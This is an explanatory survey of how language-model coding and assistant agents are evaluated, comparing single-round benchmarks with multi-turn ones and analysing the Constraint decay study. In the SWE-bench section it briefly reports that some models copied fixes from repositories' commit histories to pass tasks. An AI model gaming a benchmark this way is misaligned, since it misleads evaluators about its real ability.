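# Language-Model Agents under Structural Constraints and Changing Requirements: Single-Round and Multi-Turn Evaluation

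## Turns, rounds, constraints and changing requirements

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model, like those behind ChatGPT and Claude, works on a task by taking actions such as reading files, running commands, searching the web or calling other programs. It uses the result of each action to choose the next. Companies use agents to write and repair code, answer support requests and do research. Researchers measure how good an agent is with a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks and a method for scoring the results. Most benchmarks give the agent one complete description of a task and score what it has produced at the end. But people usually leave things out, change their minds, and set rules about how to do the work as well as what to deliver. In 2025 and 2026, several research groups built tests of agents under these conditions.

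The terms used in these tests are not standardized. "Turn" causes the most confusion, because its meaning can differ greatly between two papers that both report results "over many turns".

### The agent and its scaffold

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. It keeps no memory between calls, and it cannot run anything. It can write a request to list the files in a folder, but other software has to carry out the request. This software, called the scaffold, runs around the model and gives it instructions, tools and limits.

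*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how the scaffold and the model work together in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The scaffold assembles a prompt, the full text the model will read, from standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools and the user's message. The model then produces either a message for the user or a tool call. If it produces a tool call, the scaffold executes it, appends the output to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back to the model. This repeats until the model produces a message without a tool call, at which point the agent stops and the user can reply. The user usually wants the edited files more than this final message.

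Scaffolds vary a great deal. *Constraint decay* (Dente, Satriani and Papotti, 2026) tests models in two of them. Mini-SWE-Agent is about 100 lines of Python and lets the model act only by typing terminal commands. OpenHands has separate tools for editing files, running a terminal, searching code and tracking tasks. The same model can behave differently in each, so a benchmark score measures the model and scaffold together, as Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out.

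Many writers call this surrounding layer a "harness" instead. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) uses "scaffolding" for what the model works from (its instructions, tool descriptions and output format) and "harness" for the code that calls the model, handles its tool calls and determines when to stop. The same glossary says that many of these terms have no universally accepted definition. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) adds that the distinction is hard to maintain in practice because the running program keeps rebuilding the scaffold's contents. The distinction rarely matters for reading test scores, and "scaffold" can refer to everything around the model. An "evaluation harness" is the separate infrastructure that runs the tests and records the grades.

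### Steps, turns and rounds

A step is one tool call or one model output. A turn is one user message and everything the agent does in reply, however many steps that takes. OpenAI's developer documents set the same boundary. *Unlocking the Codex harness* defines a turn as one unit of agent work that user input initiates, and *Codex App Server* defines it as a single user request plus the work that follows. According to Bolin, an agent might make hundreds of tool calls in a single turn.

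In Bolin's example, a user asks Codex to add an architecture diagram to a project's README file. The agent reads the file, edits it and reports back, all within one turn. A new turn begins when the user replies that the diagram is missing the bike shed. The scaffold places the whole earlier exchange, including tool calls, before the new message. Every model has a context window, a maximum amount of text it can handle in one call, so when a conversation gets too long, Codex replaces the history with a shorter substitute. Late in a long conversation, the agent may therefore be working from a condensed record of what the user asked for.

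In a coding test, a round is a turn that ends with a check of the agent's work. *EVOCODE-BENCH* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces EvoCode-Bench, a benchmark with 5 to 15 rounds per task. In each round, the agent receives an instruction and edits its files from the previous round, and a program then tests the result. The agent receives the next instruction only if its work passes, a rule known as fail-stop scoring.

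The number of steps an agent takes is independent of the number of rounds in an evaluation. Dente and colleagues allowed Mini-SWE-Agent up to 300 iterations of its loop on each task, and OpenHands up to 200. Within that allowance an agent can create a directory of files, start a web server, watch it crash, read the error log and rewrite half the code. This is still a single-round evaluation, because the user gives one specification and the test scores only the final state. In a multi-turn evaluation, later user messages add to, revise or replace earlier ones, and the agent carries its history forward.

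Some sources count turns differently. Anthropic's guide describes agents as operating "over many turns", where the turns are tool calls. Its example of a "multi-turn eval" is a coding agent that receives one task, builds one piece of software and is graded once, which is a single-round evaluation under the definitions above. Shen and colleagues report "average turns", which counts exchanges between agent and model. These are steps, so the figure runs into the hundreds for tasks that have at most fifteen rounds.

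### What a solution does and how it is built

Suppose someone orders a bookshelf. "It must hold thirty kilograms of books" is a functional requirement, because it concerns what the shelf does. "No screws, only wooden joints" is a structural constraint, because it concerns how the joiner builds it. The customer can test the weight requirement by loading the shelf with books, but has to inspect the joints to check for screws.

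*Constraint decay* makes the same distinction between functional requirements and structural constraints. Its agents build a web service that stores articles, comments and user profiles. A functional requirement specifies the fields, format and status code the service returns when another program requests an article. The structural constraints govern how the service is built. The agent must use a particular database, or divide the code into four layers with dependencies running in only one direction, or access the database through an object-relational mapper, a library that translates between a program's objects and the database's tables. A visitor to the site would not notice any of this, but Dente and colleagues argue that production software needs such rules and that a benchmark that checks only behaviour rewards code with an arbitrary structure.

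They also call these rules "non-functional requirements", a term that is broader in software engineering. Shen and colleagues, for instance, use it to include performance and security, and a tester can measure response time without reading the source code. Structural constraints are narrower, since checking one generally means inspecting how the software was built.

Rules can accumulate in two ways. The opening message may contain one structural constraint or four, so that the agent has them all before it writes any code. Or the constraints may arrive one at a time, after the agent has already built something that ignores them. A four-layer architecture is easy to plan for at the start, but imposing it on a finished program can mean moving most of the code.

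### Reveals, revisions and switches

*LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (Tack, Laban and Neville, 2026) sorts changes in requirements into three kinds and gives a formal notation for them. Its example is a user who asks an agent to find a good restaurant in New York.

In a reveal, the user states a detail that was already true but that the agent didn't know, such as "I am vegan." If the agent had already suggested a steakhouse, that suggestion was defensible at the time but is now useless.

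In a revision, the user changes a detail already given, such as replacing New York with Brooklyn. The agent has to stop using the old value, not just add the new one. The error is easy to miss in this example because Brooklyn is part of New York. A restaurant in Manhattan still satisfies the original message, and it looks wrong only if the agent has registered that the newer message overrides the older one.

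In a switch, the user replaces one task with another. For example, after finding a restaurant, the user asks to book a table. Details shared by both tasks, such as the location and dietary requirements, still apply. An agent can fail by treating the booking as a new request and dropping these details, or by missing the switch and continuing to recommend restaurants.

One message can combine these. "Make it Brooklyn, and I should have said I'm vegan" contains both a revision and a reveal. The agent cannot always tell which kind it faces. Bolin's user would have used the same words whether they had wanted the bike shed from the start or thought of it on seeing the diagram.

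Shen and colleagues use different labels for changes to a codebase: extension, correction and conflict. An extension adds a capability without changing existing behaviour. A correction adjusts existing behaviour, and a conflict overturns a core assumption, so the agent has to restructure what it built. A correction is therefore a shallow revision and a conflict a deep one. An extension resembles a reveal because nothing earlier becomes false, but a user who asks for a new feature in month three may not have been withholding it in month one.

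To produce many such conversations, researchers replace the person with a simulated user, either a script or a second language model. Tack and colleagues mostly use scripts that specify each change and the turn at which it happens. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025), a small language model selects which missing detail to reveal next and words it to fit the conversation so far.

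### Turns that stand alone and turns that do not

A conversation can have many turns without testing whether an agent can keep track of them. Laban and colleagues call a conversation episodic when a grader could score each turn as a separate subtask, even if the turns are related. They contrast this with conversations in which the agent must combine information from separate turns into one answer.

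Two of their tasks show the difference. In one, the user gives the assistant a ten-sentence German document two sentences at a time, and each time the assistant must translate everything received so far into English. This task is episodic, or nearly so, because sentences three and four hardly affect the translation of sentences one and two. The assistant can keep its earlier translation and add to it.

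The other is a school arithmetic problem given in pieces. The user asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight, then says that Jay can make 20 snowballs an hour and wants 60. The answer so far is three hours. The last message adds that 2 snowballs melt every 15 minutes. Jay therefore loses 8 an hour, which leaves a net gain of 12, and 60 snowballs take five hours. The last message contains neither the question nor the target, so an assistant that read only that message could not answer. An assistant that had already answered "three hours" must withdraw that answer, not add to it. Such turns are dependent, because the correct response to the latest message depends on the earlier ones.

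The survey *Beyond Single-Turn* (2025) uses a weaker condition. It counts an interaction as multi-turn when the model's behaviour at one turn depends on earlier turns and can affect later ones, which excludes a series of independent prompts on the same topic. The survey also separates static from interactive evaluation. In a static test, the transcript is fixed beforehand, and the model supplies the next reply to a history it may not have written. In an interactive test, the model's choices affect what it observes later. Coding rounds are interactive even when every user message is scripted, because the agent works in later rounds with the files it wrote in earlier ones.

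### Checking the work

A verifier is a program that decides whether a result meets a requirement. For example, a verifier might request an article from the finished web service and confirm that the reply contains a title. Anthropic's guide stresses that a grader should distinguish what the agent reports from what is true in the environment. An agent may announce that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. Structural constraints need a different type of verifier. Dente and colleagues check the database rule by scanning the source code for signs of the prescribed database or a competing one. The verifiers in EvoCode-Bench run the agent's program and never look at its source, so badly written code can pass. This is deliberate, because agents may reach the same behaviour through different designs.

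When requirements arrive over several rounds, evaluation needs cumulative tests, which check the newest requirement and every earlier one still in force. Suppose an agent builds a page that lists restaurants alphabetically. In round two the user asks for phone numbers, and in round three for sorting by distance instead. The round-three test checks for phone numbers and distance order, but no longer for alphabetical order. Somebody has to maintain such tests by hand or nearly so, because a leftover check for alphabetical order would fail every agent that did as the user asked.

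A regression occurs when a change breaks something that worked before. If the agent sorts the page by distance and the phone numbers vanish, that is a regression, and a test of the sorting alone would miss it. Anthropic uses "regression eval" for a related but separate check on whether the agent itself, rather than the code it writes, has got worse. The eval tests whether a new version of the agent still handles the tasks the old version could.

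Agents also vary from one run to the next, so a single attempt says little. The usual measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds completely. If an agent solves a task in three attempts out of four on average, then

pass@3 = 1 − (1 − 0.75)³ ≈ 98%.

In *Constraint decay*, an attempt counts as a success for pass@k only if it passes all 291 checks in the behavioural test suite and obeys every structural constraint that applies. An attempt that passes 290 checks counts as a failure, just like one that passes none.

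A larger k makes an unreliable agent look better on this measure, because extra attempts can only raise the score. Anthropic pairs it with a stricter measure, pass^k, the probability that all k attempts succeed. For the same agent, with a 75% chance of success on each of three attempts, pass^k is 0.75³, or about 42%. The appropriate measure depends on whether the user can discard failures, as a programmer can with bad drafts, or needs a particular attempt to succeed, as a customer making one booking does.

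### From one round to many

A high single-round score may not predict reliable work when rules accumulate or requirements change. Some decline is inevitable because the chances of failure compound over rounds. An agent that has a 90% chance of passing each round, independently of the others, passes ten in a row only about 35% of the time, even if it has no special weakness for changed requirements. A worse problem would be an agent whose chance of passing a round falls because of what happened earlier, either because the history misleads it or because it has damaged its own files. One way to tell these apart is to start the agent at a later round from a reference state, a correct workspace prepared by the test designers, and see whether it can then do what it failed to do when building on its own work.

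## Why most benchmarks use one specification and one final score

The single-round format is older than language-model agents. Laban and colleagues point out that earlier models such as GPT-2 and T5 could not handle a conversation, so researchers gave them one input and scored one output. Later models could converse, and eventually act as agents, but most tests kept the single-round format.

### From one function to a whole repository

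HumanEval, which OpenAI released in 2021, consists of 164 short programming problems. Each gives the name of a Python function and a description of what it should do. The model writes the function, and a program runs tests on it. The model has no tools and no files to explore, and it gets no second message.

Early function-calling benchmarks tested tool use in much the same way. In the basic form of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a model reads function descriptions and a user's request, then writes the call that would carry it out. A program compares the call with a reference answer.

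SWE-bench (2023) moved the format to real software. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how it works. Each problem comes from a resolved issue (a bug report or feature request) in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The agent receives the issue text and the project's code from before the fix, but never sees the tests. Some tests fail on the old code and should pass after a correct fix. Others already pass and should still pass afterwards, so they catch regressions. The agent gets credit only if every test passes.

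TravelPlanner (2024) uses a similar design outside programming. Each request states dates, a budget and preferences. The agent searches for flights, hotels and restaurants, then submits an itinerary, which a program checks against the constraints. GPT-4 produced an acceptable plan for 0.6% of requests. The user speaks only once, however many searches the agent makes, though a later extension gives the constraints one after another.

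### SWE-bench scores in late 2026

SWE-bench scores are now high and hard to interpret. Most published scores are for SWE-bench Verified, 500 problems that OpenAI selected in 2024 after software engineers reviewed 1,699 of the original problems. The best score rose from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before February 2026. Later that year, Tack and colleagues tested several newer models on a sample of 50 Verified tasks in the usual single-round format, and GPT 5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Kimi K2.6 each solved 86%.

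Agents may have little room left to improve on SWE-Bench Verified. OpenAI examined 138 of its problems that the o3 model did not solve consistently, and found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark, so a score in the mid-80s is near the highest an agent could reach without luck or prior knowledge of the fixes. Every frontier model that OpenAI probed could reproduce the original fix or the exact problem text for some tasks, presumably because the projects were in its training data. OpenAI stopped reporting Verified scores and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a harder set with 731 public tasks.

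That recommendation did not last the year. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, the best models' scores on Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and about 30% of its tasks are broken. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a separate audit of the whole set, estimates that 15–24% of the tasks are unsolvable. A model can pass 80% of the tasks when 30% are broken because some of the faults make tasks easier. For example, an incomplete fix passes where the tests barely check the requested feature. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that some models also copied solutions from the projects' commit histories, which is why the independent tester Artificial Analysis had already dropped Pro from its rankings. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, proposes that every leaderboard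 publish its audit results and a second score on any cleaner subset.

Newer coding tests leave agents more room to improve. On the 100 tasks in Pigott's *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 scores 67.3% and GPT-6 Astra 63.7%, a difference that is not statistically significant. The same two models lead Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), with 45.5% and 42.8%. Pigott chose tasks that current models found difficult, so these scores don't show that agents got worse. ExpertCrowd-SWE still gives the agent one written request and grades one finished change.

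### What the format makes easy

When a benchmark has one specification and one starting point, its designers can decide what counts as correct before any agent runs. They can also test the grader. Pigott required each reference solution to score 1.0, and both the untouched project and a change with no effect to score 0. For nearly half the tasks, the grader also has to correctly classify other trial solutions, including lazy and adversarial ones.

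Automatic grading in turn makes repetition cheap. Pigott could run seven models five times each, for 3,495 scored runs. HumanEval's designers relied on repetition to estimate pass@k. If an agent makes n attempts and c of them succeed, the estimate is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n. The fraction is the chance that k attempts drawn at random all failed. With 10 attempts, 3 of them successful, pass@2 is 1 − 21/45, or about 53%. The formula assumes that all the attempts were at the same task.

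Finally, researchers can hold everything except the model constant. For its public dashboard, the Center for AI Safety ran every model on SWE-Bench Pro in the same scaffold, which offers only a command line (*Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*).

### Why turns make testing harder

If a user asks for restaurants and then writes "book the second one", the right booking depends on the list the agent gave, so benchmark designers can't write down the answer in advance. In a coding test, two agents may both pass the first round with different programs. The second request might then require one agent to change a single line and the other to rebuild its database, so they are no longer attempting the same task. The same can happen with two runs of one agent, which undermines the assumption behind pass@k that every run attempts the same task.

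A single different token early in a conversation can also change everything after it, as Laban and colleagues note. This is why most earlier multi-turn studies used classification or short-answer tasks, which are easier to grade. Others had a language model judge the conversation, but Tack and colleagues consider the reliability of such judges an open question.

A multi-turn test also needs a user. Real people are the natural choice, but they are expensive and won't behave the same way twice. A fixed script is repeatable but can't answer an unexpected question. A language model can, and tests such as tau-bench use one as the customer, but it may leak information or get the task wrong. Laban and colleagues inspected several hundred of their simulated conversations and found errors by the simulated user or other automatic components in fewer than 5%. The errors hurt the model under test in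 fewer than 2% of conversations. These rates are low, but the simulated user only had to reveal prepared facts.

The cost of multi-turn evaluation depends on the kind of task. Laban and colleagues ran more than 200,000 conversations for about $5,000, so cost is no longer much of an obstacle for short text exchanges. Evaluating agents that run code can cost more. Tack and colleagues allowed most models 100 tool calls per turn in their seven-turn version of SWE-bench, or up to 700 calls for a task that previously had one turn.

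### Early multi-turn tests

After ChatGPT made conversation the normal way to use a language model, researchers started testing models over several turns. MT-Bench (Zheng and colleagues, 2023) has 80 questions, each with one follow-up. In one, the model writes a blog post about a trip to Hawaii and then has to rewrite it so that every sentence starts with the letter A. GPT-4 grades the answers, and much of the paper is about whether its grades agree with people's. MT-Eval (Kwan and colleagues, 2024) uses longer conversations of four types, including some where the user refines an instruction and some where the model has to recall something from earlier.

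MINT (Wang and colleagues, 2024) is closer to an agent test. The model has up to five turns to solve a problem with a known answer. It runs Python code and reads the output, while GPT-4 plays a user who comments on its attempts.

Laban and colleagues argue that most multi-turn tests are episodic, like their own translation task, and that this makes models look better than they are. Their results support this. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini translated a document no worse when it arrived in parts than when it arrived whole, but both did much worse on tasks where they had to combine the pieces. A related complaint is that multi-turn tests tend to use different tasks from single-turn ones, so nobody can tell how much the turns matter.

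The criticism seems right for MT-Bench but fits MT-Eval and MINT less well. MT-Eval includes single-turn versions of its queries, and most models did worse on the multi-turn form, a year before Laban and colleagues reported a drop in their own tests. MINT's turns are not really episodic, because they all work towards one answer, but its first message contains the whole task. The later messages help the model correct its mistakes and don't change what the user wants.

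### How people use assistants and coding agents

All this would matter little if people wrote complete requests and accepted the first result. The evidence suggests that they often do neither.

Herlihy, Neville and colleagues (2024), in *On Overcoming Miscalibrated Conversational Priors in LLM-based Chatbots*, sampled 600 English queries from OpenAssistant, a public collection of chatbot conversations. They used a language model to label each query by how much information was missing. The model labeled more than 23% as missing so much that a good answer would be difficult. One user, for example, asked for places to park near 72nd Street. Many OpenAssistant users had experience writing prompts, so Herlihy and colleagues suspect that novices leave out more.

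They also found that GPT-4 usually answered such queries directly instead of asking a question, and they suggest that single-turn evaluation during training is part of the reason. The people who rate answers for training typically see one reply at a time. An attempted answer can look more helpful to them than a request for a missing detail, because they never see the better answer the request would have led to. Single-round benchmarks have a stronger form of this bias, since an agent that asks a question gets no reply and probably no credit.

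For coding agents, the best evidence comes from *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar et al., 2026), which covers almost 18,000 sessions from 707 public code repositories whose developers had chosen to log their work with agents. The sessions contain more than 229,000 user prompts, about 13 per session. In the Claude Code sessions, which make up over two thirds of the data, users interrupted the agent or pushed back on its work in 50.2% of turns, and the agent stopped to ask for clarification in about 3%.

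Pushback does not always mean that a requirement has changed, so its frequency does not show that requirements change in half of all turns. Besides interruptions, Baumann and colleagues count corrections, rejections and failure reports as pushback. In a correction, the user supplies missing information or redirects the approach, which may reveal a requirement or revise one. In a rejection, the user refuses or undoes the work. In a failure report, the user says the result is broken, but the requirement has stayed the same and the agent has failed to meet it.

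In the labels for whole sessions, the most common type of user was the "expert nitpicker", who keeps a stable goal and repeatedly corrects how the agent pursues it. "Mind changers", who change the goal itself, account for 4.6% of the sessions in which the agent wrote virtually all the committed code, and 8.0% of the others. One of them first asked the agent to hide a command and then to remove it altogether. If these figures are typical, tests in which the user replaces the task cover a fairly rare situation. Users much more often add rules about how to do the work, including structural constraints, after the agent has started.

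These sessions may not be typical. The developers are early adopters working in public, and about 16% of sessions come from the repository of the company that makes the logging tool. The data exclude sessions whose output the user threw away entirely, so they probably understate failure. Language models assigned the labels, and Baumann and colleagues warn against accepting those labels uncritically.

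SWE-bench's tasks also began as conversations. Issues and fixes in open-source projects often come out of long exchanges, and OpenAI attributes many of SWE-Bench Pro's faults to reducing these exchanges to one description. In one SWE-bench Verified task, the hidden tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions. Test designers can avoid this by specifying every detail, but then the request no longer resembles what a user would write. Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench*, which promotes a rival test with shorter instructions, shows a SWE-Bench Pro instruction of 6,008 characters. Pigott used shorter requests, with a median of 148 words, for solutions with a median of 471 changed lines.

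### The case for single-round tests

An agent can fail a seven-turn test because it forgot the second message, misread the simulated user, damaged its own files or could not write the code. A single-round test comes much closer to isolating the last cause, and without a single-round score for comparison, a multi-turn score would be hard to interpret.

Users can also turn many multi-turn tasks back into single-round ones. Laban and colleagues broke instructions into pieces, then combined the pieces in one bulleted message, and found that models averaged 95.1% of their score on the original wording. They therefore advise users who are stuck to ask the model to consolidate everything they have told it, then start a new conversation with the result. If people did this routinely, single-round scores would predict their experience fairly well.

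But users can restate only what they already know. Someone who reports a broken button learned about it from the agent's work, so they could not have mentioned it in the first message. A new conversation also doesn't undo earlier edits to a codebase, so even with a clear request, the agent may still have to deal with a bad design from the previous conversation.

Multi-turn tests often borrow their tasks and answers from single-round ones, so the two kinds of test overlap. Tack and colleagues end each conversation on the original single-round task so that the original verifier can score it. They don't have to write new answers, but the faults of the single-round test carry over. An agent that reaches the last turn of a SWE-bench conversation with a correct fix can still fail because it gave a function a different name from the one used in the tests.

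## Structural constraints in a task that does not change

Structural constraints can make an agent perform worse even when the user states them all at the start and never changes them. In *Constraint decay*, Dente and colleagues kept a program's required behaviour identical across 80 tasks and varied only the rules about how to build it. The share of checks that capable agents passed was 30 percentage points lower under the full set of rules than under almost none. Much of this large drop comes from one kind of rule, and the drop may be smaller for newer models.

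### One web service, ten sets of rules

Every agent builds Conduit, a small blogging service with 19 operations, such as registering a user, publishing an article and following an author. The prompt starts with about 500 lines of OpenAPI, a standard format for listing a service's operations and the data each accepts and returns. It then names one of eight web frameworks, libraries that receive requests and pass them to the programmer's code. Flask, FastAPI, Django and aiohttp work with Python, and Express, Koa, Fastify and Hono work with JavaScript.

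At level L0, the prompt prescribes nothing else about structure. L1 adds one of three kinds of rule, L2 adds two and L3 adds all three. The architecture rule ("clean architecture") requires the four-layer design, with each layer in its own directory. The database rule requires either SQLite, which keeps its data in a local file, or PostgreSQL, which runs as a separate server that the program must log in to. The ORM rule requires a particular object-relational mapper, SQLAlchemy for Python or Sequelize for JavaScript. An ORM needs a database, which leaves ten valid combinations for each framework and 80 tasks in total.

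The agent starts in an empty directory and writes the whole service. A test program then copies the code into a clean environment, starts the server, sends 32 requests in a fixed order and makes 291 checks, called assertions, on the replies. One assertion might check that an article has a title, and another that it counts as a favourite after the user marks it as one. The main score is the average share of assertions passed. Verifiers also check the source code against the run's structural rules, and a run that breaks any of them scores zero.

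Dente and colleagues tested seven models, some in both Mini-SWE-Agent and OpenHands, for a total of eleven configurations. To save money, they ran three of the models on only 16 of the tasks. The table gives the percentage of assertions passed at each level.

| Model | Scaffold | Tasks | L0 | L1 | L2 | L3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.5 | OpenHands | 16 | 95.6 | 97.0 | 87.3 | 78.6 |
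| MiniMax-M2.5 | Mini-SWE-Agent | 16 | 88.6 | 92.5 | 66.8 | 58.3 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | Mini-SWE-Agent | 80 | 86.4 | 66.4 | 52.6 | 46.1 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | Mini-SWE-Agent | 16 | 85.4 | 70.9 | 62.9 | 53.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | Mini-SWE-Agent | 16 | 78.2 | 49.3 | 27.1 | 48.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | OpenHands | 80 | 73.0 | 51.7 | 42.7 | 27.6 |
| GPT-5-mini | OpenHands | 80 | 65.8 | 63.2 | 56.7 | 52.2 |
| GPT-5-mini | Mini-SWE-Agent | 80 | 51.7 | 46.8 | 27.1 | 23.7 |
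| Qwen3-235B | Mini-SWE-Agent | 80 | 29.6 | 10.7 | 9.1 | 2.3 |
| Qwen3-235B | OpenHands | 80 | 26.2 | 17.7 | 3.1 | 0.8 |
| Devstral-Small | Mini-SWE-Agent | 80 | 6.8 | 4.7 | 2.3 | 2.9 |

The 30-point figure comes from the capable configurations in the first eight rows, whose average falls from 78.1% to 48.5%, a loss of 29.6 points. The smallest loss is 13.6 points and the largest is 45.4, both in OpenHands, so the scaffold alone doesn't explain the differences. The three weakest configurations started with lower scores and ended close to zero. Across all eleven, the average loss is 26.6 points, which is probably why *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (Ghimire and Damian, 2026) gives the drop as 27.

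### What each rule costs

To price the rules separately, Dente and colleagues compared pairs of tasks that differ in one rule and nothing else. For a rule c, they calculated

Δ(c) = (% of assertions passed with c) − (% passed without c)

and averaged the result over all such pairs and all configurations. One pair for the PostgreSQL rule, for example, is Flask with clean architecture, and Flask with clean architecture and PostgreSQL.

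Requiring PostgreSQL lowered scores by 19.3 points, SQLite by 14.3 and clean architecture by 9.1, with standard errors of about 2 points. The ORM rules had little effect, lowering scores by 1.5 points for SQLAlchemy and 0.6 for Sequelize, both within the margin of error.

The name "constraint decay" is therefore a little misleading. It suggests that performance falls because rules accumulate, but most of the drop comes from the database rules and hardly any from the ORM rules. The ORM result compares using an ORM with writing database queries by hand, and agents often got both wrong, so it doesn't mean that agents find ORMs easy.

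"Use PostgreSQL" may also be more than a rule about structure. At L0, an agent can keep every article in the program's memory, because the tests run against one live server and never check that data survives a restart. Once the prompt requires PostgreSQL, the agent also has to define tables, open connections and write queries. The average run read about 1.0 million tokens (word fragments) at L0 and 3.1 million at L3, and it wrote twice as many at L3 as at L0. The L3 agents were building a bigger program, and some of the loss would presumably appear with any extra component of that size.

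Dente and colleagues reasonably call a database fundamental to a production-ready service, so the 9.1 points lost with clean architecture are better evidence of how much a purely structural rule lowers scores. The architecture's layers add nothing to what the service has to do.

### Programs that obey the rules but don't work

Broken rules account for little of the loss, even though a run that breaks one scores zero. When Dente and colleagues dropped this penalty and counted only assertions, the average loss among capable configurations shrank from 29.6 points to 28.4 (30 to 28 in their rounding). Of the constrained runs that passed the tests, at most 0.7% broke a rule.

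The verifiers are easy to pass. A program needs only three of the four layers, and it can pass the ORM check by loading the library without using it. Agents may therefore have broken more rules than the study detected. This would not change the 28.4-point loss, which doesn't depend on the verifiers.

Dente and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify the failed runs of two models in Mini-SWE-Agent. Logic errors, where the server starts and offers the right operations but behaves incorrectly, made up about 71% of failures for both models. In a sample of 50 logic errors, GPT-5.2's labels matched a human's 49 times. For Qwen3-Coder-Next, which failed 194 of 240 runs, nearly half of the logic errors involved data storage. In 25.5% of the logic errors, a query ran but returned the wrong results, and in 21.2%, the program crashed because it misused the database or the ORM. Only 1% of this model's failures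 were rule violations.

These figures pool runs from all levels, so they show why agents fail in general, not why they fail more often under constraints. Some of the causes have little to do with structure. Over a fifth of Qwen3-Coder-Next's logic errors were authentication mistakes, mostly from misreading the prefix on a login token. MiniMax-M2.5 failed 28 runs, ten of them because Fastify rejects submissions with an empty body.

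### How 78.6% of assertions can mean one perfect run in twelve

MiniMax-M2.5 in OpenHands had the best L3 result, passing 78.6% of assertions, but its pass@1, the share of runs that were fully correct, was only 8.3%. The subset has four L3 tasks, each run three times, so 8.3% is one fully correct run out of twelve.

If failures were independent, an agent with a 99% chance of passing each of the 291 assertions would pass all of them in about 5% of runs.

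Failures come in clusters because the requests run in sequence and later ones depend on what earlier ones created. If the service can't publish an article, the tests can't comment on it or mark it as a favourite, and 212 of the 291 assertions belong to the group of requests that covers these features. One bug might cause a single assertion to fail, or more than a hundred. An average of 78.6% could come from twelve services that each have a few faults, or from ten that average 94% and two that never start.

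Dente and colleagues prefer the assertion score because it gives credit for partial progress and varies less between runs. It is still a poor measure of how much work remains. A 30-point loss doesn't mean that 30% of the features are missing, and a programmer might repair some of these services by changing one line.

### Frameworks

The choice of framework made as much difference as the other rules combined. Across three models, both scaffolds and all levels, agents passed an average of 51.4% of assertions with Express, 50.7% with Koa and 49.3% with Flask. They did worse with aiohttp (38.4%), Fastify (31.7%), Django (25.4%), FastAPI (24.2%) and Hono (18.5%).

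Dente and colleagues attribute the failures to hidden conventions. Express, Koa and Flask do little that the programmer hasn't written out. Django finds and loads parts of a program automatically, and FastAPI checks incoming data against type annotations, so an agent can write code that looks sensible and still fails. This explanation doesn't cover Hono, which came last although it works much like Express. Hono needs an adapter to run in the study's environment, and Dente and colleagues suspect that the models' training data included few examples of that step.

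Individual results vary widely around the averages. With FastAPI, Qwen3-Coder-Next passed 63.1% of assertions in Mini-SWE-Agent but 28.9% in OpenHands, while GPT-5-mini stayed below 25% in both. Qwen3-235B did badly with every framework, which lowers all the averages.

Every task prescribes a framework, so even L0 has one structural constraint. If agents could choose their own framework, they might pick one they handle well and score higher at L0. The full set of structural constraints could then lower scores by more than 30 points.

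### Adding features to existing code

Programmers usually work on existing code, so Dente and colleagues also made 20 tasks from it. They took five open-source versions of Conduit that already had layers, PostgreSQL and an ORM, and deleted one or more features, such as commenting. The deletions ranged from about 160 to 2,600 lines, and the agent had to restore the features. The prompt gave no structural rules, so the agent had to infer them from the remaining code.

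GPT-5.2 completed 55% of these tasks in OpenHands and 50% in Mini-SWE-Agent, from a single run of each. The other models completed between 13.3% and 48.3%.

Dente and colleagues present the feature tasks as a check that the difficulties aren't limited to building from scratch. These agents often failed in existing code too. The results can't show decay, because there are no versions of the tasks without the structure to compare against, and Dente and colleagues acknowledge that they can't isolate the constraints as the cause. If anything, the results suggest that existing structure may help. MiniMax-M2.5 in OpenHands got 38.3% of the feature tasks entirely right, compared with 8.3% of the L3 tasks. The feature tasks require less code, but they also give the agent a working database connection and many examples to copy.

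### One contract, sixteen tasks and older models

Because all the tasks use Conduit's API contract, any peculiarity of that contract affects every score. *BackendForge* (2026) is much broader, with 56 services of about 42 operations each. But it tests services only through web requests, which can't distinguish a layered program from an unlayered one. A benchmark with that range of services and some structural verifiers would be a good test of whether constraint decay generalizes.

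The 16-task subset is a bigger problem, because the results for the strongest models come from it. It covers four frameworks and adds the rules in a fixed order: clean architecture, then PostgreSQL, then an ORM. To check that the subset was representative, Dente and colleagues ran six configurations on both sets and found that the scores had a correlation of 0.976. Despite this high correlation, the losses were larger on the subset. For the four capable configurations in this comparison, the average loss from L0 to L3 is about 32 points on the full set and 43 on the subset. GPT-5-mini in OpenHands lost 13.6 points on the full set and 34.5 on the subset. Part of the reason may be that the subset has no SQLite tasks, only PostgreSQL ones, which lower scores more. MiniMax-M2.5, Kimi-K2.5 and GPT-5.2 might well have lost less if they had attempted all 80 tasks.

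GPT-5.2's score fell to 27.1% at L2, then unexpectedly rose to 48.0% at L3, when the prompt added an ORM. Dente and colleagues suggest that naming the ORM made it clearer how the program should access its data. That is possible, but each score is based on four tasks, and if the server never starts on one of them, the score drops by 25 points. MiniMax-M2.5 also scored slightly higher with clean architecture than without it, so an added constraint doesn't always lower the score.

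Dente and colleagues presented the study at the Conference on Language Modeling in October 2026, with the 30-point figure unchanged. By then, newer models had overtaken the ones they tested, and nobody seems to have published a rerun.

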